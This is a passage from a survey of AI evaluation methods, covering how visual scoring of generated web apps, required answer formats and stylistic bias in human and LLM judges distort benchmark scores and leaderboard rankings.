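|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.853 | 0.283 | 0.223 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.818 | 0.330 | 0.251 |
| Claude Opus | 0.764 | 0.336 | 0.261 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.715 | 0.313 | 0.233 |

GPT-5.5 made the applications that looked most like the designs and behaved worst. Its applications also looked better and behaved worse than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.4. The differences in behavior are small for a benchmark of ten applications, so they may be due to chance. Still, the results give no sign that a better-looking application is more likely to work.

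The last column, which Guo and colleagues treat as the main measure of success, also depends partly on appearance. A button that works perfectly but is 100 pixels from its expected position, without overlapping it, gets 0.3 for location and therefore 0.3 overall. That is reasonable if the task is to follow the design, but the behavior column is a better measure of whether the application works.

Training can also move the two scores in opposite directions. When Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to imitate the code of working pages, its visual score on IWR-Bench rose from 34.06% to 38.60%, but its functional score fell from 20.62% to 15.77%. The same thing happened on Vision2Web, where the visual score rose from 28.90% to 32.46% and the functional score fell from 42.19% to 37.17%. This makes it less likely that the visual gain on IWR-Bench came only from the model reaching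 fewer of the difficult screens. A developer who tracked only screenshots would have thought the training was working. A second training stage, which rewarded passing tests as well as visual resemblance, raised both scores above their starting points on both benchmarks.

### Judging function from a screenshot

A judge model that rates a web page's layout, color and functionality from a screenshot can tell whether the page has a search box, but not whether the search works. If someone removes the code behind the search button without changing its appearance, the screenshot is identical, so the judge has no basis for changing its rating. A "functionality" rating from a screenshot therefore measures whether the page looks as though it would work. The same limit applies to people who vote for one of two pages without clicking on anything. Pan and colleagues use screenshots to find visual faults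 in their own system's websites, but not to check clicks, because a broken click doesn't show up in a picture.

The judge in IWR-Bench sees screenshots from before and after an action, which provide more evidence than a single screenshot. In one task, the software clicks the ninth star to rate a film, and the judge checks that a message confirming a rating of 9/10 has appeared. This catches a button that does nothing, but not a page that shows the message without saving the rating. To catch that, a test has to reload the page or inspect the stored data, as some Vision2Web tests do.

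In their survey, Zhao and colleagues argue that scoring pages by how they render makes evaluation easy to scale but biases the field toward appearance. The earlier benchmarks that Chen and colleagues compare with their own show this bias. Of the seven for rebuilding web pages, only one tests interaction, and only one step at a time. However, Chen and colleagues chose these benchmarks to show what was missing, and others from the same period do test whole workflows.

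### When appearance is the task

Visual fidelity is a real requirement. A company that pays for a design expects its website to match it, and customers may not find a working checkout button in the wrong place. Newer results also suggest that appearance is no longer easier to get right than function. GPT-5.6-Luna passes about three quarters of the Vision2Web tests for sites without a server, but its visual score on the same tasks is 38%.

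Appearance also takes much less work to score than function. The designer has already made the picture of the finished design that a visual test needs, but a functional test requires someone to decide what each control should do and how to check it. Guo and colleagues first tried to have AI agents mark the controls on their designs, but the agents made so many mistakes, especially with small buttons and links, that people had to mark all 3,253.

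For some pages, there is little to test besides appearance. In Vision2Web, 100 of the 193 tasks ask for a single static page that looks right on a desktop computer, a tablet and a phone, and the benchmark scores these on appearance alone. 1D-Bench likewise covers a job that front-end engineers do, turning a finished design into code. A high score on either is good evidence that a model can build a restaurant's menu page, but testing whether it can build a booking system requires trying to book a table.

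## How required output formats distort capability scores

Most capability benchmarks aren't meant to test formatting, but they still require answers in some format, such as a letter on the last line or a field in a JSON object. This can lower a score in two ways. The scorer may miss a right answer because the model wrote it in an unexpected format, or following the format may lead the model to a worse answer. A missed answer is a measurement error that a better extraction rule can fix. A worse answer is a real result, but it only shows what the model can do under that requirement, and the model might do better if it could answer freely.

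### Scoring the same outputs again

The cleanest way to find missed answers is to keep the model's responses and change only the scoring rule, which Berriche and colleagues call *re-scoring*. Any change in the score comes from the new rule. In *re-generation*, the evaluator changes something earlier, such as the prompt, and collects new responses. The score may then change because the answers are better, because the scoring software can read them more easily, or by chance.

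Suppose a model ends its answer to the GSM8K problem about Janet's ducks with `#### $18`, and the scorer marks it wrong because of the dollar sign. Re-scoring the same response with a looser rule recovers the point. But we need new responses to find out whether the model reasons better when it doesn't have to write `####`.

Berriche and colleagues used both methods in their cybersecurity audit. They ran 10 models on eight benchmarks with 48,662 questions and found 15 recurring faults that change scores without any change in the model. These are some of the largest effects:

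| Benchmark and model | Fault | Original score | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged | Exact match rejects answers followed by other text | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 | The software stops the model at its first line break | 0% | 85.9% |
| SecEval, GPT-5.4 | A five-token limit makes every request fail | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| CTI-Bench, Gemma-4 | Unreadable answers don't count toward the total | 100.0% | 0.2% |

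Exact matching clearly missed correct answers from Primus-Merged, a small model specialized in cybersecurity. Its score rose by 79.7 points when the same responses only had to begin with the stored answer (prefix match).

Re-scoring couldn't have helped Qwen3.6, because its output contained no answer. The model writes out some reasoning before it answers, and a line break in that reasoning stopped the output. GPT-5.4 didn't answer either. The service that ran it rejects token limits below 16, so it returned error messages. The model's 0.3% score came from letters in those messages that happened to match the right option.

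A format problem can also raise a score. Only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers were readable, and both were right. Its score is 100% if only the readable answers are counted and 0.2% if all the questions are. Neither is a good measure of the model's capability. When Berriche and colleagues standardized the settings and had an LLM judge read the answers, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

Most effects are much smaller than these. Changing the extraction rule affected the scores of eight of the ten models, but the median gap was 1.3 points. Even when the average gap is small, a few models' scores may be badly wrong, and readers can't tell from a leaderboard which ones they are.

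Berriche and colleagues tested how far such faults affect comparisons by running all the benchmarks through a common harness, a program that applies the same settings wherever the tasks allow. Nine of the 10 models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. On MMLU-CS, a set of 100 computer-security questions, the old and new rankings had a correlation of −0.47, so models that had ranked high tended to rank low. All four cybersecurity models fell by three to seven places on that benchmark.

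The harness changes prompts, length limits and extraction rules together, so missed answers don't account for all of this movement. Berriche and colleagues describe the harness as a diagnostic tool and note that some of its choices, such as how to treat invalid answers, have defensible alternatives.

### Two kinds of missed answer

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, tested 36 open models on 15 tasks and asked them all to finish with "Final answer:" and the answer. A rule-based scorer can mark a correct answer wrong because it fails to find the answer or because it fails to match it with the stored one, for example when the model added a few words. The researchers compared the rule-based verdicts with those of an LLM judge, which agreed with human graders 97.5% of the time.

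| Model and type of task | Total effect on accuracy | Answer not found | Answer not matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B, finding answers in a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 |

Gemma-3 27B followed the required format almost perfectly and still lost 28.7 points, so a high compliance rate doesn't show that the scorer is reading answers correctly. Losses also vary within a model family, and larger models aren't always less affected. The format rule lowered Qwen-3 32B by about 18 places in the multiple-choice ranking, while Qwen-3 4B rose by three or four.

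Strozzi (2026), in *Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers*, nearly published a false conclusion because the initial scoring missed correct answers. The study asked whether small models improve at reasoning tasks after training on worked procedures. It extracted answers by looking for a line beginning with `ANSWER:`, which all the training examples contained. Under that rule, a trained model with 2 billion parameters scored 82.5%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a much stronger model, scored 80.0%. When an LLM judge graded the same stored responses, Haiku scored 98.5% and the small model 91.5%. Haiku had been solving the tasks but stating its answers in ordinary prose.

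The same study reports a larger gain that is harder to interpret. Before training, Qwen3.5-4B passed none of the 200 tasks under the original scoring but about 85% with an LLM judge. Strozzi attributes the zero to the missing `ANSWER:` line, but only 167 of the tasks used the extraction rule. An LLM judge already graded the other 33, so a missing line can't explain why the model failed all of those too. The rescoring also used newly generated responses instead of the stored ones. Haiku's gain is better evidence because only the grading changed.

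Parsing also made a large difference in *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on new problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad. In these problems, students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. Most models, including the strongest, struggled to give their answers as the required list, so the researchers wrote extra parsing rules that, among other things, remove Markdown symbols. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 75.1 out of 100 with these rules and averaged 60.1 in a separate set of runs without them.

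Those runs were separate, so the 15-point difference isn't purely an effect of parsing. With so few problems, chance can move a score by several points. GPT 5.6 Sol scored 52.2 with the extra rules and 55.8 without them, although better parsing should only raise scores. Still, the olympiad's jury gave Opus 79.5, enough for a gold medal. The jury also gave marks for explanations, so its score isn't directly comparable, but it suggests that 75.1 is more accurate than 60.1. Opus leads GPT 5.6 Sol by 23 points with the extra rules and by four without them.

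### How much prompt sensitivity comes from scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspected that scores change when a prompt is reworded because of how answers are scored. Researchers usually attribute such changes to a weakness of the model. The team gave seven models 12 versions of each prompt on six benchmarks, varying the wording and details such as whether the options had letters or numbers.

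On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompts under the usual scoring. With an LLM judge, the range was only 17 points. Hua and colleagues also report a standard deviation of half a point for the judge's scores, which is inconsistent with that range because 12 scores that span 17 points must have a standard deviation of at least about 3.5. Either figure is still far below the original variation. With the judge, the average correlation between different prompts' rankings of four open models also rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

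Software that recognizes equivalent expressions can be an alternative to an LLM judge. The usual scoring on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, already used such software, and the rankings were as stable as with the judge.

Multiple-choice benchmarks are usually scored by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and taking the highest, without the model writing a response. Using a judge instead requires the model to write an answer, which changes the task as well as the scoring. Neither method always gives the higher score. In the audit by Berriche and colleagues, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% on RedSage-Bench when it wrote its answers and 86.6% when the software compared probabilities, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% with written answers and 59.2% with probabilities.

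Some sensitivity to the prompt remains. Hua and colleagues had people grade answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemma-2's answers got the same verdict every time for only 52% of the questions. It answered the rest correctly with some prompts and incorrectly with others. These changes mostly cancel out in an average, so a benchmark score can be stable even though the model's answer to a particular question isn't. That helps people who compare averages more than someone who needs a dependable answer to one question.

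### Whether asking for JSON makes answers worse

A required format can also change the content of a model's answers, apart from any errors in scoring them. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) tested this with requests that have many equally good answers, such as "Name a tree." Asking for the reply in a data format made the models' choices slightly more predictable on average. The change was large enough to detect individually in only six of the 44 models, and all six moved toward the most common answers. Because the requests had no single correct answer, these results don't show whether the format affects accuracy.

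The debate about accuracy began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), in which Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned worse in formats such as JSON than in free text. They used a simple form, with one field for reasoning and another for the answer, to isolate the effect of structure on reasoning.

In *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!* (2024), Long and colleagues pointed out that Tam and colleagues' scores hadn't separated formatting failures from wrong answers. According to Yuan, Zhao and colleagues in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (2025), a critic named Kurt repeated the experiments on the same datasets and found that structure improved the results. Kurt argued that the original prompts for free and structured answers weren't comparable. If one prompt explains the task better, the difference in scores may come from the prompts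 rather than from JSON.

In the linguistics challenge, ten teams submitted systems both with and without JSON output, and the JSON versions scored 4.66 points lower on average. That is a large difference when the winning system scored about 20. But JSON output may not explain all of it, because a team's two versions could differ in other ways. The scores also don't show whether the JSON answers were worse or only harder to read.

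### The format tax

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, designed a larger experiment to find where the loss occurs. They define the format tax as

format tax = performance with a free answer − performance with a required format

A positive number means that requiring a format hurts performance. The researchers tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download, and four closed models, available only through a company's service. The models answered competition mathematics problems, science questions and logic puzzles in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX.

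To avoid missing answers, the researchers had the software search the text of any response it couldn't parse. On the mathematics problems, this search still missed correct answers inside the markup, which made the drop in scores from the required format look larger. They therefore used an LLM judge for those problems.

Each model answered freely, then with a prompt that requested a format, and then with that prompt plus constrained decoding, which enforces the format. Comparing the last two conditions separates the effect of the prompt from that of the *decoder*, the software that picks each token. The table shows average changes in percentage points for some of the models.

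| Model | Accuracy with free answers | Format requested | Format also enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (open) | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B (open) | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B (open) | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 nano (closed) | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano (closed) | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (closed) | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

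Across the six open models, accuracy fell from 61.5% with free answers to 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and to 55.7% when the decoder enforced it. The request alone accounts for about 72% of the loss. The three newer closed models lost no accuracy when the prompt requested a format, so the loss isn't an unavoidable result of structured output.

Many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which the averages don't show. When the prompt requested a format, the open models got about 24% of the questions they had answered correctly in free text wrong. That alone would have lowered their score by nearly 15 points, but the net loss was about four, so they must also have gained roughly 10 points on questions they had got wrong in free text. Much of this change is probably ordinary variation between one response and another.

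In a few cases, a required format helped for an identifiable reason. About 16% of OLMo 3.1 32B's free-form answers to the logic puzzles were guesses with no reasoning, and a form with a reasoning field made it write out its reasoning. Nemotron 3 Nano tended to start its free-form answers by filling in a table before it had worked out the puzzle, and JSON gave it a field to reason in first.

Required formats also lowered scores on writing tasks, which have no single right answer. Qwen3-8B's quality rating fell by 13.7 points when it had to write in LaTeX. When Lee and colleagues removed the LaTeX commands and had the judge rate the plain text, the loss was still 10.1 points, so the judge's bias against markup explains only a small part of it.

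### Answering first and formatting later

If models lose accuracy because they have to reason and format at the same time, separating the two tasks should help. In Lee and colleagues' two-turn design, the model answers the question before it is told about the format, then puts that answer into the format in a second turn. This improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two. The average gain over a single turn was 6.8 points.

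On the science questions, Qwen3-8B scored about seven points higher with two turns than with free answers alone, so removing the tax cannot explain the whole gain. The second turn may let the model correct a mistake, or the software may find answers more easily in a structured response than in free text.

Letting a model reason in a hidden scratchpad before writing its visible answer also helped. It nearly eliminated the drop in scores on reasoning tasks, even though the prompt still requested the format. It didn't help on writing tasks, and it significantly lowered scores in 11 of the 72 comparisons.

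Lee and colleagues suggest that required formats hurt performance by changing how much a model writes. In 71% of about 110,000 response pairs, the structured response was shorter than the free one. Correct answers became wrong most often when length changed most, in either direction. This is consistent with the benefit of hidden reasoning, which the format doesn't constrain, but it is only a correlation, and difficult questions may cause both unusual lengths and unstable answers.

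### Prompt or decoder

The 72% share is an average over six models, and individual models can behave quite differently. GPT-5.4 nano did slightly better when the prompt requested a format, but its accuracy on mathematics fell by 59.4 points when the decoder enforced XML. It wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer should have been. Its predecessor didn't do this with the same prompt. Lee and colleagues think OpenAI had trained the newer model for enforced JSON, and that the training didn't carry over to other formats.

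Verma found that most of the accuracy loss came from the decoder. Requesting JSON changed the accuracy of three models by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing it in the decoder lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. An early run put Qwen3-8B at only 27.2% because a length limit cut off its reasoning. Verma tested only three models, so the results don't overturn Lee and colleagues' average, but they show that it's unsafe to apply that average to a particular model.

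*Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues from theory that enforcing a format does no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a failure. Lee and colleagues wanted to measure reasoning, so they gave credit for right answers in broken JSON, which many applications would reject. Enforcement in Lee and colleagues' experiment raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% but slightly lowered the measured reasoning score. It could still help a company that needs valid data.

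### Longer forms and weaker models

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that the harm depends on how much capacity a model has to spare. The main experiment used 100 of the hardest problems from MATH and a long JSON form. The form asked for the solution, a restatement of the problem, an estimate of its difficulty, common mistakes to avoid and a check of every step, among other things. A long list of demands might hurt a model in any format, so Fan also wrote a prose prompt that asked for much the same information without JSON, which addresses the kind of objection Kurt raised.

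| Model | Short prompt, free answer | Detailed prose | Long JSON form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku scored 28 points lower with JSON than with prose, but most of that difference came from a length limit rather than from JSON damaging its reasoning. Haiku uses far more words than Sonnet to solve the same problems, and with the long form, 49% of its responses reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192, Haiku's score rose to 84.0%, higher than its score with detailed prose under the lower limit.

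GPT-4o-mini is a clearer example of a model giving worse answers, because none of its responses reached the output limit and quadrupling that limit raised its score by only about two points. Its score fell by about nine points when the prompt asked for more detail, and by another 19 when that detail had to be in JSON.

Longer forms can lower scores sharply. GPT-4o-mini scored 58.3% with a light form that had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, about the same as the 59.0% it scored with free answers in the same batch of runs. Its score fell to 47.1% with a medium form and 36.3% with a long one. A form with no reasoning field can be even worse for some models. GPT-4o scored 58.7% with the light form but 17.0% when it could give only the answer. Without a reasoning field, the model can't write out the working it needs, as when Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to answer GSM8K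 problems without written working.

On competition mathematics, Lee and colleagues found that asking Haiku 4.5 for JSON raised its score by about one point, whereas Fan found that it lowered the score by 36. The choice of form helps explain the difference, since Lee and colleagues used a simple form and most of Fan's loss came from a long one that didn't fit within the limit.

Fan's claim that stronger models are safe from format effects is less secure. Sonnet scored 93% with the long form in one batch of runs, but 60% and 63% when Fan repeated the test later. Fan attributes the drop to changes in Anthropic's service rather than to the format. But Sonnet's scores with free answers and shorter forms stayed the same, so whatever changed hurt Sonnet only when the form was long, which looks like a format effect in a strong model.

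Fan also reports a drop in accuracy for Opus 4.7, which was among the strongest models at the time. It solved 96.2% of 133 AIME problems when it could answer in any format and 91.0% when it had to answer in JSON. The difference is seven problems, which could be chance (p = 0.09). Combining these results with those from a set of science questions gives p = 0.024, but Fan chose to combine them after seeing the data and describes the analysis as exploratory.

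Fan's test of formatting later is also flawed, because it shortened the form as well as delaying it. Haiku's score rose from 54.3% with the original form to 82.0% when it solved the problem in free text before filling in a much shorter one. But Haiku scored 86.0% with a medium form and no delay, so the shorter form could explain its whole gain. The delay may have helped GPT-4o-mini, which scored 56.7% with it and 47.1% with the medium form.

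### No effect in 43 of 48 scenarios

Yuan and colleagues report more reassuring results for GPT-4o, with no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. They tested the model on eight reasoning datasets, including GSM8K, using free text, JSON, XML and YAML. To keep the prompts comparable, they converted one template into each format and kept the same two fields, reasoning and answer. They also varied the instructions, in case a format mattered only with certain wordings.

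The 48 scenarios are 24 pairs of a dataset and a format, each counted once at a strict threshold for statistical significance and once at a looser one. At the strict threshold, format had a significant effect in two of the 24 pairs, and about one would be expected by chance. In one, JSON lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 96.5% on a task about tracking shuffled objects, and in the other, YAML raised it from 94.0% to 97.7% on a task about joining the last letters of words.

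A statistically insignificant result doesn't prove there is no effect. On a dataset about running computer systems, JSON raised accuracy from 25% to 33%, but the study counts this as no effect because the difference could be due to chance. The evidence for no effect is stronger on GSM8K, where scores in all four formats were between 95.1% and 95.8%. But GPT-4o solves almost all of those problems, so a format was unlikely to lower its scores much.

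These findings agree with Fan's, which showed no loss for GPT-4o with a light form, even on hard problems, and a loss of about 14 points with the long one. Together, the studies suggest that a simple form with room for reasoning lowers scores little or not at all for recent closed models and by a few points for many small open models. A long form, a tight length limit or an enforced format that the model handles badly can lower scores far more. A benchmark that requires answers in JSON may be fair to one model and unfair to another, so an evaluator who wants to compare their reasoning should also test them with free-form answers.

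### Long move lists and "The Illusion of Thinking"

A 2025 dispute that didn't involve JSON raised the same problem. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used puzzles of increasing size to test models that reason at length before answering. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small versions but failed completely on large ones, and the researchers concluded that the models' reasoning had a basic limit.

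*The Illusion of Thinking* tested models on the Tower of Hanoi by having them write out every move. A tower of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so ten disks take at least 1,023, and a single illegal move makes the whole answer wrong. Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the largest puzzles exceeded the models' output limits, and that models did well when he asked for a short program to print the moves instead. Asking for a program changes the output format while keeping the same puzzle, but it may also make the task easier, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could recall without working anything out.

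Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the objection differently in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They distinguish *planning*, deciding which steps to take, from *execution*, carrying them out. In their view, the models in the Apple study knew the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many steps, but failed in execution.

To isolate execution, the researchers gave models a task that required no planning. Each model received a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, it got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. The researchers checked that formatting mistakes weren't the main cause.

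A small error rate per step can ruin a long answer. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it gets t steps right with probability p^t. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it would complete the 1,023 moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle only 36% of the time, compared with 90% of the time at 99.99%. A slight gain in accuracy per step can therefore take a model from usually failing to usually succeeding without any change in its ability to plan.

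Real models did worse than this formula suggests because their accuracy fell as they went on. Sinha and colleagues showed why by inserting mistakes into the record of a model's earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more the model made. Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem and could carry out far more steps in a single turn, over 2,100 for GPT-5 and 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

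These results show that a puzzle's length can make a model fail even when it has the right method, but they don't show that length caused every failure in the Apple study. Shojaee and colleagues reported that one model almost always solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves, yet failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Length can't explain that failure. The model may have planned badly, or its training data may have included far fewer river-crossing puzzles.

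Execution is arguably part of reasoning, too. Sinha and colleagues themselves define a reasoning task as one that requires planning the steps and then executing them. A model that loses track after 200 correct moves has failed such a task, and the scorer is right to mark it wrong. But that failure doesn't show that the model couldn't find the plan. To test that, an evaluator would need puzzles that are hard to plan but have short solutions, such as the river crossing.

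## How style affects human and model graders

Open questions put to a chatbot often have no required format and no reference answer. One model may reply in two sentences and another in two pages with headings, bullet points and bold type. A person or an LLM judge then picks the better answer, and if length or layout influences that choice, it also affects the score.

Graders can give style more weight than accuracy. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji showed deliberately flawed answers to crowd workers, experts and language models. They rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

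### From votes to a ranking

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website that ranks models by such choices. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. Each model has a strength, β, and for any two models A and B:

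logit P(A beats B) = βA − βB

The logit of a probability P is ln(P / (1 − P)), the natural logarithm of the odds. If βA is 0.405 higher than βB, the odds that A wins are e^0.405, or 1.5 to 1, so A should get 60% of the votes. If the two strengths are equal, each model should get half.

Arena's software estimates the strengths with a logistic regression, which finds the values of β that make the recorded votes most probable. For each vote, the data contain the winner, a 1 for the model shown on the left, a −1 for the model on the right and a 0 for every other model. Because one regression covers all the votes, it can also compare two models that were never paired, through the opponents they share.

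This equation has no term for the reason behind a vote. If voters like long answers, a wordy model gets a higher β, just as it would if its answers had become more accurate.

### Adding style to the equation

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the regression:

logit P(A beats B) = βA − βB + γ · (styleA − styleB)

The new coefficient, γ, measures how strongly style affects votes, and it is the same for every model. Li and colleagues used four style features, each with its own γ: length in tokens and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. They divided the difference in length by the two answers' combined length. A 20-token difference therefore counts as only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

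Here is an example with invented numbers. In a group of votes, A's answers have 600 tokens, B's have 200, and A wins 60% of the time. The length difference is (600 − 200) / (600 + 200) = 0.5. Suppose the regression on all of Arena's votes gives γ = 1 for length, and the two models' answers are otherwise formatted alike. Then:

0.405 = (βA − βB) + 1 × 0.5

so βA − βB = −0.095. The model that won 60% of the votes would be expected to win only about 48% if the answers were equally long.

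The regression can separate the effect of style (γ) from model strength (β) only because the length of a model's answers varies. If model A wins less often when its answer is short, that is evidence that length matters. When two answers have the same style, the style term is zero and only the models' strengths affect the predicted result. A preference for bullet points therefore has little effect on the ranking if all the models use them equally.

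### What the adjustment changed

The adjustment reordered the 2024 leaderboard. GPT-4o-mini, whose high rank had puzzled people, and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

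In August 2025, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that its search leaderboard would not use style control by default, which suggests that style control was already the default for ordinary chat. Arena had noticed that style affects votes on search answers differently, so it made the unadjusted Bradley–Terry model the default for search while it studied the difference. Search scores under that default include voters' preferences about style, whereas style-controlled chat scores exclude the part of those preferences that the style features capture.

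LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds to the list of things Arena adjusts for. In May 2026, Arena also began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had turned into contests partway through. Voters in these contests favored the model on the left, and they favored models from the same organization as the one that had answered earlier in the chat, so Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

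We can't infer from the 2024 rank changes how much style control changes the order of current models, because that depends on how differently those models write and how much voters still care about style.

A more basic difficulty, which Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that the analysis is observational. Arena records which answers were long and which ones won, but an answer may be long because it contains something useful. They give the example of a step-by-step explanation of a reasoning problem, which can make an answer both longer and better.

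In the invented example, suppose that half of the γ for length reflects the better content of longer answers. An adjustment for length alone should then use γ = 0.5, which gives βA − βB = 0.405 − 0.25 = 0.155, and A would win about 54% of votes at equal length. So whether A is slightly worse or slightly better than B depends on how much of γ reflects content, which we can't determine from the votes.

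### Restyling answers without changing their content

An experiment can avoid this problem by giving graders two versions of the same answer. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) did this with five LLM judges. In 50 pairs, one version used Markdown formatting and the other was plain prose. In another 50, one version was about 2.8 times as long as the other but was supposed to be no better. The judges could call a tie, and a tie was the correct verdict for every pair.

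The table shows how often each judge preferred the Markdown or longer version, minus how often it preferred the other. A score of 0 means no overall preference, and 1 means the judge always chose the Markdown or longer version.

| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
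| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

These are large effects. A judge that never called a tie would have to choose the Markdown version 88% of the time to score +0.76. Soumik averaged the formatting results over both answer orders, so a preference for the answer shown first can't explain them. Soumik calls style the dominant bias in every judge, but Llama's preference for length was slightly stronger than its preference for Markdown.

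Soumik also cut 25 answers short and had the judges compare them with the complete versions. All five judges, including those that favored padded answers, chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. A preference for longer answers is therefore sometimes correct, and training a judge to ignore length altogether would make it worse at recognizing missing content.

Two people compared 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Soumik concludes that the judges are biased and that Markdown didn't make the answers much more readable. This is plausible for the judges near the top of that range. But with only two people and 30 pairs, the human figure could easily be ten points too low or too high, so the evidence that a judge at 73% is biased is weak.

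The small human preference fits the Arena data, in which headings, lists and bold type affected votes much less than length did. Style can affect LLM judges' scores quite differently. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, strongly favored Markdown but slightly favored shorter answers. An evaluator therefore shouldn't use values of γ estimated from human votes to correct an LLM judge's scores.

Experiments that restyle answers can unintentionally change more than one feature. Adding headings and bullet points, for example, may also make an answer longer. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) controls for length when selecting answers for its tests of formatting bias, so that a preference for longer answers isn't mistaken for a preference for attractive formatting.

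### Correcting an LLM judge

Better instructions can make a model judge agree more with people. Soumik had judges score each answer on five criteria, reason step by step and repeat the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. On MT-Bench, a set of chat answers with human preferences, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. The gain doesn't show that the judges paid less attention to formatting, because people's preferences depend partly on style and a judge could agree with them more often by sharing their biases.

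*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) adjusts scores after the judge has given them. It compresses the scores according to how sensitive the judge is to formatting, so that models whose scores may differ only because of formatting end up closer together. With one open-weight judge, the adjusted scores correlated with the originals at more than 0.8. That is reassuring if the original ranking was mostly sound, but if it was biased, the correlation doesn't show whether the new ranking is more accurate.

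A stronger check compares the judge's preferences with a different kind of measurement. According to *Style Outweighs Substance*, LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. Training a model on such a judge's preferences may therefore raise the judge's ratings without improving the qualities those measures test.

### Experts grading professional work

Chat answers are usually short, and voters may give them little attention. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals grade much larger pieces of work in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark with 1,320 tasks (220 of them public) from 44 occupations. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average and require files such as spreadsheets, slides and legal or medical documents. For the public tasks, experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's without being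 told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour.

The graders considered structure, style and appearance as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the original study, matching or beating the human's work in 47.6% of comparisons. It was especially good at document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 at following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude also had the best results for every type of file except plain text, where GPT-5 led. The plain-text tasks come from different kinds of work, though, so layout may not be the only reason GPT-5 did better on them.

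According to the graders' written reasons, GPT-5 lost to the human mainly because of formatting errors, whereas Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed the instructions. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors.

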